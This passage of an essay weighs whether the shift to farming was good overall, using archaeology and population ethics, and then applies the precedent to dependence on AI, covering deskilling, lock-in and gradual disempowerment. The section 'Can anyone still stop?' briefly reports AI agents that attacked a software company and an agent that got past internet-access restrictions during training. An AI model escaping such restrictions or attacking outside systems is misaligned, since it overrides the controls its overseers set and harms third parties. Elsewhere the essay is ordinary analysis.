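That is slightly more than the step from a community with no higher authority to a small chiefdom. Once Mayshar and colleagues accounted for cereals, more productive land had no detectable effect. Cereal growers also seemed to pay heavier taxes, but the necessary data existed for only 56 societies.

The calculation would overstate the effect of grain if climate shaped politics in other ways, for example through tropical disease. More than two-thirds of the records also describe the first half of the twentieth century, some 5,000 years after the first states.

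Ancient cities provide evidence from closer to the period in question. Mayshar and colleagues divided the map into one-degree squares and looked for Old World cities founded before AD 400. Of the squares where wild relatives of cereals could grow but those of roots and tubers could not, 21% contained such a city, compared with 1.3% of other squares. The association remained when they compared places within the same present-day country, so differences between whole regions don't fully explain it.

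Mayshar and colleagues also studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Countries became more hierarchical where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals. But most of this change came in the sixteenth century, while they say that Europeans and Africans adopted American crops mainly in the seventeenth. European conquest of the Americas also began in the sixteenth century. About two-thirds of the estimated effect remains when colonies are excluded, but the early timing still weakens this test.

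Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, reproduced the main results from the Ethnographic Atlas but found them fragile. When they limited the influence of the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect of cereals fell by half and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.19). Among societies that grew mainly cereals or tubers, those that depended more on farming were more hierarchical whichever crop they grew. Cook and colleagues did not retest the evidence from ancient cities.

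New Guinea's food supply increased without a switch to grain. Sweet potatoes arrived from the Americas in the seventeenth century, and food production and population rose substantially. People raised more pigs and slaughtered them at great feasts, but no state emerged in the highlands, so a larger harvest was evidently not enough to produce one. The highlanders also fought one another constantly, so the absence of a state did not bring peace.

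### Which came first

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to work out the order of events. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often cultures along its branches had gained or lost states, grain and intensive farming. They counted farming as intensive if it used irrigation, or methods such as fertilising that let farmers use a field more often.

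The estimated rate of state formation was zero in cultures without grain and low but positive in those with it. Intensive farming made a state about twice as likely to emerge, but the effect was larger in the other direction, with states making intensive farming about six times as likely. Societies with states also abandoned main crops other than grain at about nine times the rate of societies without them.

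If this order is right, states caused some of the hard work that people attribute to farming. Early farmers could leave exhausted land fallow and clear another plot, which took much less labour than irrigating fields or cropping them constantly. A ruler who wanted a larger harvest from the same valley had a reason to demand the extra labour.

*Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses*, a preprint responding to the study, argues that this method cannot identify what caused states to form. One reason for caution is that the model treats crops and governments as inherited from ancestral cultures, but people also copy their neighbours and conquerors impose their own rule. Opie and Atkinson found much the same order when they changed their assumptions about the ancestors of large language families. But their evidence linking grain to taxation came from only 83 societies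 and became weak under one of those changes.

In 14 of the states in Opie and Atkinson's data, people relied mainly on crops other than grain, usually roots or tubers, so the estimated rate of zero does not mean that every state lived on grain. Most of these 14 states were in tropical Africa, where Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and the state.

### Protection, irrigation and cities without rulers

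Taxpayers may have received something in return. Mayshar and colleagues built a model in which stored grain attracts bandits until theft yields no more than foraging. In the model, even a selfish ruler can leave farmers better off than the bandits would. The ruler commits to a limited tax so that people keep planting grain, and hires only as many tax collectors as bring in enough to cover their own wages.

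This compares farmers under a ruler with farmers robbed by bandits, so it does not show that a ruler helps people who were not being robbed. Mayshar and colleagues give no evidence on how common bandits were.

States may also have helped to organise irrigation. Nature links the building of tidal irrigation systems to the first city states, although villagers could have begun such works before anyone ruled them. Baten and colleagues found that stronger legal systems were linked to greater height, which suggests that some states did more for their people than others.

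Rulers probably had to treat their subjects better if the subjects could leave. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that defeated villagers in the Amazon could move elsewhere and live much as before, while those in Peru's valleys were hemmed in by desert, mountains and sea. According to the essay *The Origins of States*, a recent paper by David Schönholzer and Pieter François similarly finds that states emerged in rich environments that were hard to leave. The essay criticizes the paper for leaving out the capture of slaves and concubines, who had no choice about joining.

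Scott argues that people in Southeast Asia escaped the rice-growing valley states by moving into the hills, where they stayed free by foraging and growing roots and tubers. Mayshar, by contrast, calls productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" in the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), because they prevented states from forming and held back economic development. Both could be right, since people facing forced labour may benefit little from development that takes many centuries.

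In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow cite large early settlements with no sign of rulers to argue that people could live together in large numbers without accepting a hierarchy. The lack of a palace is weak evidence that nobody was in charge, but house sizes give their argument some support. In *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, Ortman, Bogaard and Munson (2025) found that neither denser settlement nor higher productivity reliably predicts how unequal a community becomes. In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman (2025) also questions whether growth in scale makes inequality inevitable.

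Two Greek cities of the fourth century BC had very equal housing. Olynthos scored 0.18 and Halieis 0.10, both below the average for sites without farming. But many Greek households owned slaves, who had no houses of their own to measure, so these scores show only that citizens could live in fairly equal houses in a city.

### What grain made possible

Grain gave rulers a food that they could seize, measure and move, and few large states managed without it. But in Opie and Atkinson's data, 386 of the 462 societies that grew mainly grain had no state. States were still more common among these 462 societies (about 16%) than among other societies (4%).

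Much of the heavy work and childhood illness of the first farming millennia came from farming and settled life. States could make later farmers' lives worse through forced labour, war and badly timed taxes, and by crowding people into cities where infections spread easily. The evidence cannot show what share of the harm each caused.

Dickson Mounds is one of the clearest cases of declining health, but it is especially hard to tell whether farming or hierarchy was responsible. Kincaid, another settlement in what is now Illinois, had a Gini score of 0.6 in about AD 1050, roughly a century before people at Dickson Mounds were farming maize intensively. If the people at Dickson Mounds had to give food to powerful neighbours, hierarchy caused some of the harm that seems to come from a maize diet. Researchers cannot tell from their bones whether they grew too little food or had to give too much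 of it away.

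## Was the change good overall?

Farming allowed far more people to live, and many of them probably lived worse than foragers had. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how to weigh the number of lives against their quality, which more excavation cannot settle. Philosophers study this question in population axiology, which concerns how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, ever live. A farming world could be better or worse than a foraging one without anyone being to blame, since nobody decided that the world should farm.

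### Five million foragers or 200 million farmers

Suppose a region could have had either 5 million foragers, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, or 200 million farmers, each with a lifetime welfare of 6. Lives with welfare above zero are worth living, and those below zero are not. These numbers are invented.

On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare. On the average view, it is the one with more welfare per person. Critical-level views change the total view by setting a bar above zero. A life makes the world better only if its welfare is above that bar, and makes it worse if its welfare is below. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives the formula:

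value = number of people × (average welfare − critical level)

| View | Foragers | Farmers | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 million | 1,200 million | Farmers |
| Average | 10 | 6 | Foragers |
| Critical level of 4 | 30 million | 400 million | Farmers |
| Critical level of 7 | 15 million | −200 million | Foragers |

The two populations are equally good if the critical level is about 5.9, so a small disagreement about how good a life must be for adding it to count as an improvement can reverse the answer.

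The total view also gives a different answer if farmers' lives were bad enough. At a welfare of 0.25 each, 200 million farmers have a total of 50 million, the same as the 5 million foragers. Below 0.25, the total view ranks the foragers' outcome higher. At −1 each, the farmers' total is −200 million, and every additional farmer makes the outcome worse.

On the total view, the answer depends mainly on whether early farmers' lives were worth living. The total has to include the many children who died young, and a life consisting of a few weeks of illness may well count as negative. The skeletons of those who grew up show infection, poor growth and heavy work, but people can endure all of these and still have lives well worth living. Farming was probably a change for the better on this view, though nobody can measure the point at which a life becomes worth living.

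### The repugnant conclusion

The argument for the total view is that a life worth living is good, and more good things are better than fewer. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared lives to bottles, noting that two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle.

Parfit also showed that this reasoning leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. His original statement, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), is that however well ten billion people live, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". In the farming example, anything over 5 billion people at a welfare of 0.01 would be better than the 5 million foragers at 10.

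The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains how people who don't accept the total view can still reach this conclusion by small steps. If 5 million people at 6 are added to the 5 million foragers at 10 without affecting them, this doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have good lives. A population of 10 million people all at 8.1 seems better than this mixed population, because average welfare is higher (8.1 instead of 8) and everyone is equal. It must then also be better than the original 5 million at 10. Repeating the steps produces ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, until life is barely worth living.

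Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Greaves cites Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who argue that biases distort people's reaction to it. For instance, people may be unable to imagine very large numbers. Parfit (2016) replied that even if we cannot imagine such numbers, we can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better.

The farming example doesn't depend on the dispute over the repugnant conclusion, because a life with a welfare of 6 is far better than one barely worth living. Most people accept some loss in quality of life in exchange for a larger population. *Population Ethics*, an introduction to the subject, points out that almost everyone would prefer our world of 8 billion people to a world with one slightly happier person. Someone can therefore reject the repugnant conclusion and still think that farming was worth it. That position is much harder to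 hold if early farmers' lives were only just worth living.

### Objections to the average view

Diamond and Harari judge farming by how well individuals lived and don't think population growth makes up for worse lives, so the average view fits their complaint better than the total view does. The average view also avoids the repugnant conclusion.

But the average view gives no weight to how many people enjoy a good life. Kitcher points out in *Parfit's Puzzle* that a world of one or two people could then be the best. Two foragers with a welfare level of 11 would be better than 5 million with a level of 10. Having a very happy child would make the world worse if everyone else were happier still. Parfit also imagined a world in which everyone's life is hellish. On the average view, adding people whose lives are slightly less hellish would improve that world.

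On the average view, adding miserable lives can even be better than adding good ones, an implication philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. If 5 million people with welfare of 6 join the 5 million foragers, average welfare falls to 8. If 500,000 people with welfare of −5 join them instead, it falls only to about 8.6, so the average view ranks this second outcome higher.

Critical-level views have the same problem. With a critical level of 7, 200 million farmers at 6 have a value of −200 million, while 10 million people at −5 have a value of −120 million, so the second population ranks higher. Lowering the level makes such results less shocking but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, because a huge population just above the level can then outrank a smaller one with much better lives. Still, these views reflect the reasonable idea that a life should be more than barely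 tolerable before its existence improves the world.

Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* also describes views that replace the single level with a range. On these views, adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If the range ran from 2 to 8, neither the foragers nor the farmers would be the better population.

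Another compromise multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with population but eventually levels off. Extra people then matter a lot in a small population but very little in a large one. Farming would be better if this number were more than 1.67 times as large for 200 million people as for 5 million. The theory doesn't specify where the number should level off, so its defenders could conclude that farming was better or that it was worse.

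Better theories may not remove these problems. Greaves describes several proofs that no ranking can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that almost everyone finds compelling, such as avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions.

### Were later farmers harmed?

Both total and average views treat people as interchangeable. Many people would rather ask whether farming made anyone worse off, but this raises the non-identity problem, because farming changed who was born and most later farmers would never have existed without it.

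Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived even a moment later, they would very probably have had a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* repeats Parfit's question of how many people alive today would have been born if nobody had invented railways. Farming changed far more than railways did, including whom people met, where they lived and how soon one birth followed another. Within a few generations, almost nobody in a farming region would have existed if their ancestors had kept foraging. A stunted girl in a Neolithic village therefore did not lose a healthier life as a forager, because she could never have had one.

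In Parfit's best-known example, a community decides to use up its resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and much worse after that. But the decision changes who is born, so the people who suffer later owe their existence to it. If early farmers ate well until population caught up with the food supply, their descendants were in much the same position as those later people.

Parfit summed up the person-affecting intuition as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that is right, and later farmers had lives worth living and would not have existed without farming, then farming was not bad for them. Comparing skeletons can show that farmers lived worse than foragers, but not that farming made those farmers worse off.

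Farming made some people worse off who would have existed without it. They include foragers who were already alive when farmers took their land or brought new infections, and children who were already born when their parents took up farming. On a person-affecting view, these people are the clearest victims of the transition, though they were few compared with everyone born later.

David Boonin accepts that choices like the one in Parfit's example are not wrong, as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He argues that our intuitions mislead us because low welfare is normally a sign that someone has lost out, and we forget that here it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that many people keep this difference clearly in mind and still think the community acted wrongly. Parfit (2017) adds that, on such narrow principles, it would not be worse if there were no people at all.

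Another view, that creating extra people is neutral, is hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding 200 million farmers is exactly as good as adding nobody, whether they live at a welfare level of 6 or 8. The two farming worlds would then be equally good, although everyone in one of them is better off. John Broome used this kind of argument to reject exact neutrality.

David Heyd and Ralf Bader avoid the contradiction by denying that such populations can be ranked. Bader applies this to any two populations of different sizes, so there would be no answer to whether 200 million farmers are better than 5 million foragers. That may appeal to anyone who finds the calculation absurd, but it would also stop us from saying that a world gets worse when adding one person turns everyone else's life from bliss to hell.

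We could instead count only the people who would exist either way, who are the 5 million foragers alive at the start. Farming would then be good if the first harvests made those foragers better off, even if all 200 million later farmers lived in torment, a conclusion few people could accept.

A more promising approach is to measure harm against the best life the same person could have had. Suppose a girl in a northern Linearbandkeramik village, where families may have favoured boys, has a welfare of 6 but would have had 8 if her family had shared food equally after her birth. She suffers a harm of 2. This explains how unfair families or greedy rulers harmed farmers, even if farming itself did not. But a foraging world and a farming world would have no people in common after enough generations, so nobody in either counts as harmed unless some third option was available. Without one, this method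 ranks the two worlds as equal, however much better one is.

Some philosophers think something can harm a person without leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On their account, being stunted or sick is bad for a child even if she could not have existed without those conditions. This fits the ordinary belief that hunger harms children. But foragers were hungry and sick too, so showing that farming was worse would still require some way to add up harms across different people.

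In his 2017 article, Parfit proposed combining both concerns. In his view, one outcome can be better in one way because it gives people a greater total benefit, while another can be better in a different way because it benefits each person more. If existing with a good life counts as a benefit, farming is better in the first way and foraging in the second. This principle describes the conflict well, but it does not determine which consideration matters more, and Parfit offered it as only one of several beliefs we should hold.

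### Violence and freedom

Any comparison of welfare has to include parts of life that leave little or no trace in bone. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the evidence on foragers' lives and doubted many of the positive claims about them. He often found that the sources for these claims gave them little support or contradicted them.

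He put violent deaths at 330 per 100,000 people a year among the Murngin of Australia, 160 among the Tiwi, also of Australia, and 42 among the Ju/'hoansi. Estimates for the world today range from 7.4 to 35.4. Foragers evidently differed a great deal. Over 30 years, a person would have about a 9% chance of dying violently at the Murngin rate and a little over 1% at the Ju/'hoansi rate.

These figures compare foragers with people today, not with early farmers. Skeletons suggest that violence could rise or fall with farming: head injuries became rarer in the Levant but were common at Çatalhöyük. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) argues that larger populations fought larger wars. It also objects that recent foragers may be unusually violent because farmers have left them so little land. But larger wars do not necessarily put each person at greater risk, so it remains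 unclear whether early farmers were safer than the foragers before them.

Freedom is just as hard to compare. Karnofsky concludes in *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad* and his later review that women in most recent forager societies had little or no say in the group's affairs and no chance to lead. Men's power over women therefore probably did not begin with farming. But mobile foragers could often walk away from a bully, whereas later farmers who left might lose their fields and stores, and some had rulers who would not let them go.

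Karnofsky found no solid evidence on foragers' friendships, mental health or sense of meaning. He thinks life before farming was noticeably worse than life in rich countries today, but probably somewhat better than life just after farming began. His review therefore counts against the idea of a lost paradise much more than against Diamond's claim about early farmers.

### How satisfied people say they are

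Researchers can survey people living today, but not those who lived through the transition. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world who lived by farming, herding, fishing or foraging, mostly with very little money. They rated their satisfaction with life at an average of 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Four sites averaged more than 8, about as high as the richest countries.

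The wording of the question may explain some of these high scores. The worldwide Gallup poll asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible lives, and people tend to give lower answers to that question. The difference averaged a full point in the most recent comparison, which is too small to explain scores above 8 in places where most people earn less than $1,000 a year.

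The survey did not compare foragers with farmers, and it left out villages with 20 or fewer households, which would exclude many forager camps. Both the highest average, 8.6 in the highlands of Guatemala, and the lowest, 5.1 in Zimbabwe, came from farmers, so whether people farm does not explain that gap. Differences between villages explained much more of the variation than differences in individual wealth did.

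Foragers have also given high scores. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), 145 Hadza averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, higher than a Polish group and every other society in the comparison. In a follow-up post, *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, Karnofsky found no fault with the study but doubted that the result would hold up. He reasoned that it covers only one forager society, that participants may have understood the questions or their role differently, that happiness elsewhere usually rises with wealth, and that the score seemed suspiciously high. The first two reasons are fair, but the last two partly assume what the study was meant to test.

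*Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral and warned that cultures differ in how they express happiness. Nautilus criticises a popular account for portraying Hadza life as "extreme happiness and leisure".

These surveys give some support to the belief that ordinary farming lives can be well worth living without wealth or much medicine, and the total-view case for farming depends on that belief. But people may get used to hardship and say they are satisfied. The surveys also leave out children who died, and we cannot tell from a low satisfaction score whether a life is worth living.

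### Credit for medicine and wealth

Many people would say that farming was worth it because it eventually led to vaccines, anaesthetics and long lives. The best argument for this is that modern medicine needs laboratories, writing and many people who do not produce their own food, which a few million scattered foragers could hardly have supported. If farming was necessary for later progress, a full account of its consequences has to include that progress.

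But farming alone was not enough. People farmed for more than 10,000 years before the last two centuries, when Karnofsky thinks life improved for the average person. Much of that improvement came from science, sanitation and industry, which most farming societies never developed independently. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* treats the long-term benefits as beyond question, but suggests that transitions like this one contributed to them indirectly. Anyone who credits farming with everything it made possible must also blame it for slave plantations and industrial war.

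Including later generations can change the ranking even on the average view, which counts everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 generations of 200 million farmers have a welfare of 6, and that the next ten generations, of 8 billion people each, have a welfare of 12. The average is 10.8, higher than the foragers' 10. Farming does even better on the total view. Anyone who uses the average view to condemn farming must therefore judge it over a limited period, or expect modern lives to be worse or fewer than in this example.

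Later gains may outweigh a loss, but they don't compensate the person who suffered it unless they reach that person. A child who died of rotavirus in a Neolithic village gained nothing from the vaccine that protects children today, and neither did a forager whom farmers drove from a river valley. The essay similarly argues that people living through a transition have no reason to welcome it for its distant benefits unless they are completely impartial between themselves and future people.

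Some early farmers might have accepted a harder life to give their grandchildren a better one. But for thousands of years, farmers' grandchildren mostly lived no better than their grandparents had, and the people who eventually gained were born hundreds of generations after the early farmers.

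## What the precedent suggests about reliance on AI

Several writers have used the farming transition to warn that people could adopt AI for sensible reasons, come to depend on it and end up worse off with no way back. Parts of that story fit the evidence on farming well. But AI differs from grain in ways that make some of the harms easier to avoid and could make one of them much worse.

### Who makes the comparison

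O'Lemmon (2022), in *The worst mistake 2.0?*, compares farming with the digital revolution, which he thinks is widening inequality and concentrating power in a few companies. He doubts that societies will ever choose to go back, just as most never willingly gave up farming. In his Irish Examiner column *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?*, Tony Lowes warns that AI may raise total output while leaving many workers worse off. Both rely on Diamond's picture of early farmers as short, sick and overworked, which is accurate for only some places.

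A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that the shifts to farming and industry each harmed most of the people who lived through them, even though later generations gained. Its author gives odds of 2 to 1 that, even if very advanced AI has turned out reasonably well by 2040, people will agree it did clear net harm for a while. The author also admits that there are very few historical cases, and that AI may have more in common with the appearance of a new intelligent species than with any earlier technology. Early harm is also not a general rule, since vaccines and sanitation helped people almost from the start.

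Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes competitions in which someone gains an advantage by sacrificing something valuable, and everyone else must make the same sacrifice or lose. Eventually nobody is ahead and the valuable thing is gone. The blog post *Notes From Moloch* lists farming among the essay's examples, because foraging may have been the better life but farming wins when competition is fierce enough.

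Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* predicts that people will come to depend on AI much as they did on farming, though it never mentions farming. It compares people's future with that of wolves that became dogs. It also predicts that AI will be as hard to remove as a motorway that cuts through a city, because too many people will rely on it.

The most developed argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which says that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work. If AI does that work instead, people could lose their influence without any AI system rebelling.

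### Good for each user, but who keeps the gain?

Early gardeners risked only a few days' work, and people can try AI with just as little risk. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes experiments in which ChatGPT immediately improved people's scores on reasoning problems. Participants overestimated how well they had done with its help, so they could see that AI helped them but not exactly how much.

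The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

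Perhaps the tools work less well than expected, or the profits will come later. Competition could also be passing the gains to customers. Suppose several firms sell a report for £100 that costs them £90 to write. One firm uses AI to cut the cost to £50 and earns £50 a report until its rivals copy it and the price falls to £60. Every firm then earns £10 a report again, and a firm that returned to the old method would lose £30 on each one.

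The firms are locked in and no better off, but each customer saves £40. This differs from farming, where population growth used up the extra food. If the customers are people, competition over AI can leave them richer.

Using AI gives no one an advantage in a contest for a fixed prize if all the competitors use it. If every job applicant uses AI to polish an application, nobody's chances improve and recruiters have more to read. Competition may also remove safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business to firms that hand more decisions to AI.

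### Do people lose the old skill?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study covered colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, both in the three months before their centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

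Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. But the centres did not introduce AI at random, and differences in patients or season could have contributed. Okumura and colleagues reported more encouraging results from a single centre. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved both with and without AI, though weaker doctors showed no significant improvement from learning with it.

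Experiments give clearer evidence of cause, though over much shorter periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that after brief AI help with mathematics and reading, people gave up sooner and did worse when they immediately went on to work without it. Programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. These results show that AI can interfere with learning, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

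In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and then without it. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. That may be because weaker solvers asked more often, but how much people still reasoned for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked.

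Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research that found pilots' manual flying skills largely intact, but their ability to track the situation, diagnose faults and decide what to do next had declined. If other professions follow this pattern, people will keep routine skills but lose some of the judgment they need when the machine fails.

Junior staff may never acquire the skill. Some junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, which would make replacement more likely.

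A loss of this kind would take a long time to show. Suppose people in a profession work for 35 years, and from now on newcomers learn only with AI. After ten years, about 71% of the workforce would still have trained without it, so the profession could cope with a long AI outage. After 35 years, nobody would have. Skills would disappear much faster than foraging skills did among early farmers, but slowly enough that a manager could ignore the loss.

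### More output than people can check

A village that had grown too large to live on wild food could not return to foraging even if everyone remembered how. The equivalent would be AI doing more work than people could take back, and this is most likely to happen first in software. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

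If ten programmers can maintain three times as much code with AI as without it, a firm that gives up AI must hire 20 more programmers or discard two-thirds of its code. Discarding code can be expensive, but a firm can do it, whereas a Neolithic village with more children than it could feed without farming had no such option.

So far, the amount of code has grown much faster than the amount of finished software. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang report that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures held for the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Testing and review may be slowing releases, or much of the extra code may be of little use. Either way, the public's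 dependence on software has not yet grown as much as coding activity.

### What multiplies when births do not

Unlike farming, AI has no obvious way of raising human births. Wealth no longer reliably raises them either. O'Lemmon notes that women in rich places such as Singapore and Taiwan have about one child each. Extra output therefore need not go toward supporting a larger population.

Reliance on AI can spread as firms grow and copy AI systems, rather than through population growth. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that use AI well could grow and replace those that don't, even if their staff like the work less. But workers can sometimes change employers or vote for different rules, whereas a child born to farmers had little chance of becoming a forager.

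On the total view, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, the extra people farming supported could make up for farmers' lower welfare. If AI made people's lives worse without increasing the population, only the welfare of the AI systems themselves could make up for the loss, and nobody knows whether AI systems have welfare.

Because AI could change working life within a decade, the non-identity problem hardly arises. A 45-year-old programmer who loses a career to AI is the same person who would otherwise have kept it, and is worse off as a result.

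People can also see more of what is coming than the first planters could. O'Lemmon stresses that the effects of digital technology are visible as they happen. This foresight is an advantage, but it is not enough to stop firms that each expect their rivals to continue.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

Early states depended on what farmers grew. If each worker on a ruler's land grows two rations and must eat one to survive, the ruler can take 1,000 rations from 1,000 workers. Taking more would starve the workers and shrink the next harvest, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to leave them enough to live on.

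Now suppose a machine can grow the same two rations for half a ration in upkeep. A thousand machines would leave 1,500 rations to spare. The ruler could give 1,000 people one and a half rations each for no work, and they would live better than before. But the ruler could also keep everything without hurting the harvest, because the harvest would no longer depend on feeding people, and feeding them would only reduce what the ruler keeps.

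Reliance on AI could end worse than farming did, because a firm or an army run mostly by machines could prosper while the people around it did not. Farming could spread only if enough farmers survived and raised children, however unhealthy they were. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about harmful customs, which in the past tended to disappear when they ruined the communities that followed them.

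Crediting much of the spread of schooling and political rights to the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may give too favorable a view of the past. The same need led early rulers to capture people and stop them from leaving. It kept farmers alive but did not make them free or well fed.

The Mercatus Center argues that even a very capable AI system would need people to pay its bills and repair its cables, and so would have reason to keep them around. That reason lasts only until machines can do the repairs, and an AI system might need far fewer people than are alive now.

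None of this has happened on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. In a 2026 update to their "Canaries" study of jobs and AI, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no widespread displacement, but they find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the only cause, but these young people would have become the next generation of experts.

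### Can anyone still stop?

Leaving AI could mean that developers stop building more powerful systems or that users stop relying on the ones they have. Events in 2026 provide more evidence about developers than about users.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concluded in July that its own AI agents had probably attacked the software company Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI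 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A leading company can therefore stop for a while, at some loss, when the danger is clear and the faulty system is its own. Committing in advance to stop has proved harder. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company without that lead is in much the same position as a village whose neighbours would take any field it left empty.

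The way out of such a position is for everyone to slow down together, and AI companies have better means of arranging that than Neolithic villages had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of development. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). But the accord is voluntary, so it would be weakest when a company had the most to gain by breaking it.

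These pauses mainly affected models still in development, so they don't show whether users could manage without AI. Most probably could for now. The Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of procedures without AI. That is a worrying fall, but a crowded village without fields would be in a far worse position. Giving up AI will become harder as more services require it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the law, where people often have little choice but to use a lawyer.

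### The optimists' case

The simplest defence of relying on AI is that losing a skill doesn't matter if people never have to work without the tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people working with AI are often more capable than people alone, that the field evidence for lost skill is thin, and that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. A doctor who finds more cancers with AI is helping patients, whatever she could do without it. But this defence depends on the tool being reliable, affordable and under someone's control. After a good harvest, a Neolithic farmer could have defended relying on wheat in much the same way.

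Better design may prevent much of the loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to AI when feedback made them think about how they were using it. Other research has found that assistants that withhold direct answers can keep later performance from falling, but don't raise it above that of people who had no AI. Companies can change an assistant in weeks, whereas early farmers could do little about how many people a valley had to feed. But companies will need a reason to make these changes, since users often want the quick answer.

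*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that competition looks hopeless only because Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that cooperation could win if they were 95% selfish. This argument works well where a few companies can watch one another, but it applies poorly to the spread of farming in Europe, which required only that farming families have more surviving children, not that anyone be selfish.

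Lowes suggests using the gains from AI to shorten working hours and retrain people, and this option may be the strongest reason for hope. There is no growing population to absorb those gains, so governments can decide who gets them while voters and workers still have influence.

### How to spot a trap early

Employers and governments could measure the effects of AI while there is still time to respond.

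| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How well professionals do on randomly chosen days without AI | Results keep falling, and practice does not restore them |
| How many trainees can do the job alone | The share falls with each new intake |
| How many staff a service needs during an AI breakdown | More than it could find |
| How much AI output a person has checked | The share falls while serious errors rise |
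| Pay, free time and the price of necessities | None improves although output grows |
| Household income from work and other sources | The total falls as a share of the economy |

Breakdown drills would give the most direct evidence of lock-in. A hospital could switch off its AI for a day, with extra staff on hand, and record what slows down or goes wrong. It could still stop using the AI if working without it took 10% more staff, but it would be locked in if that took three times as many.

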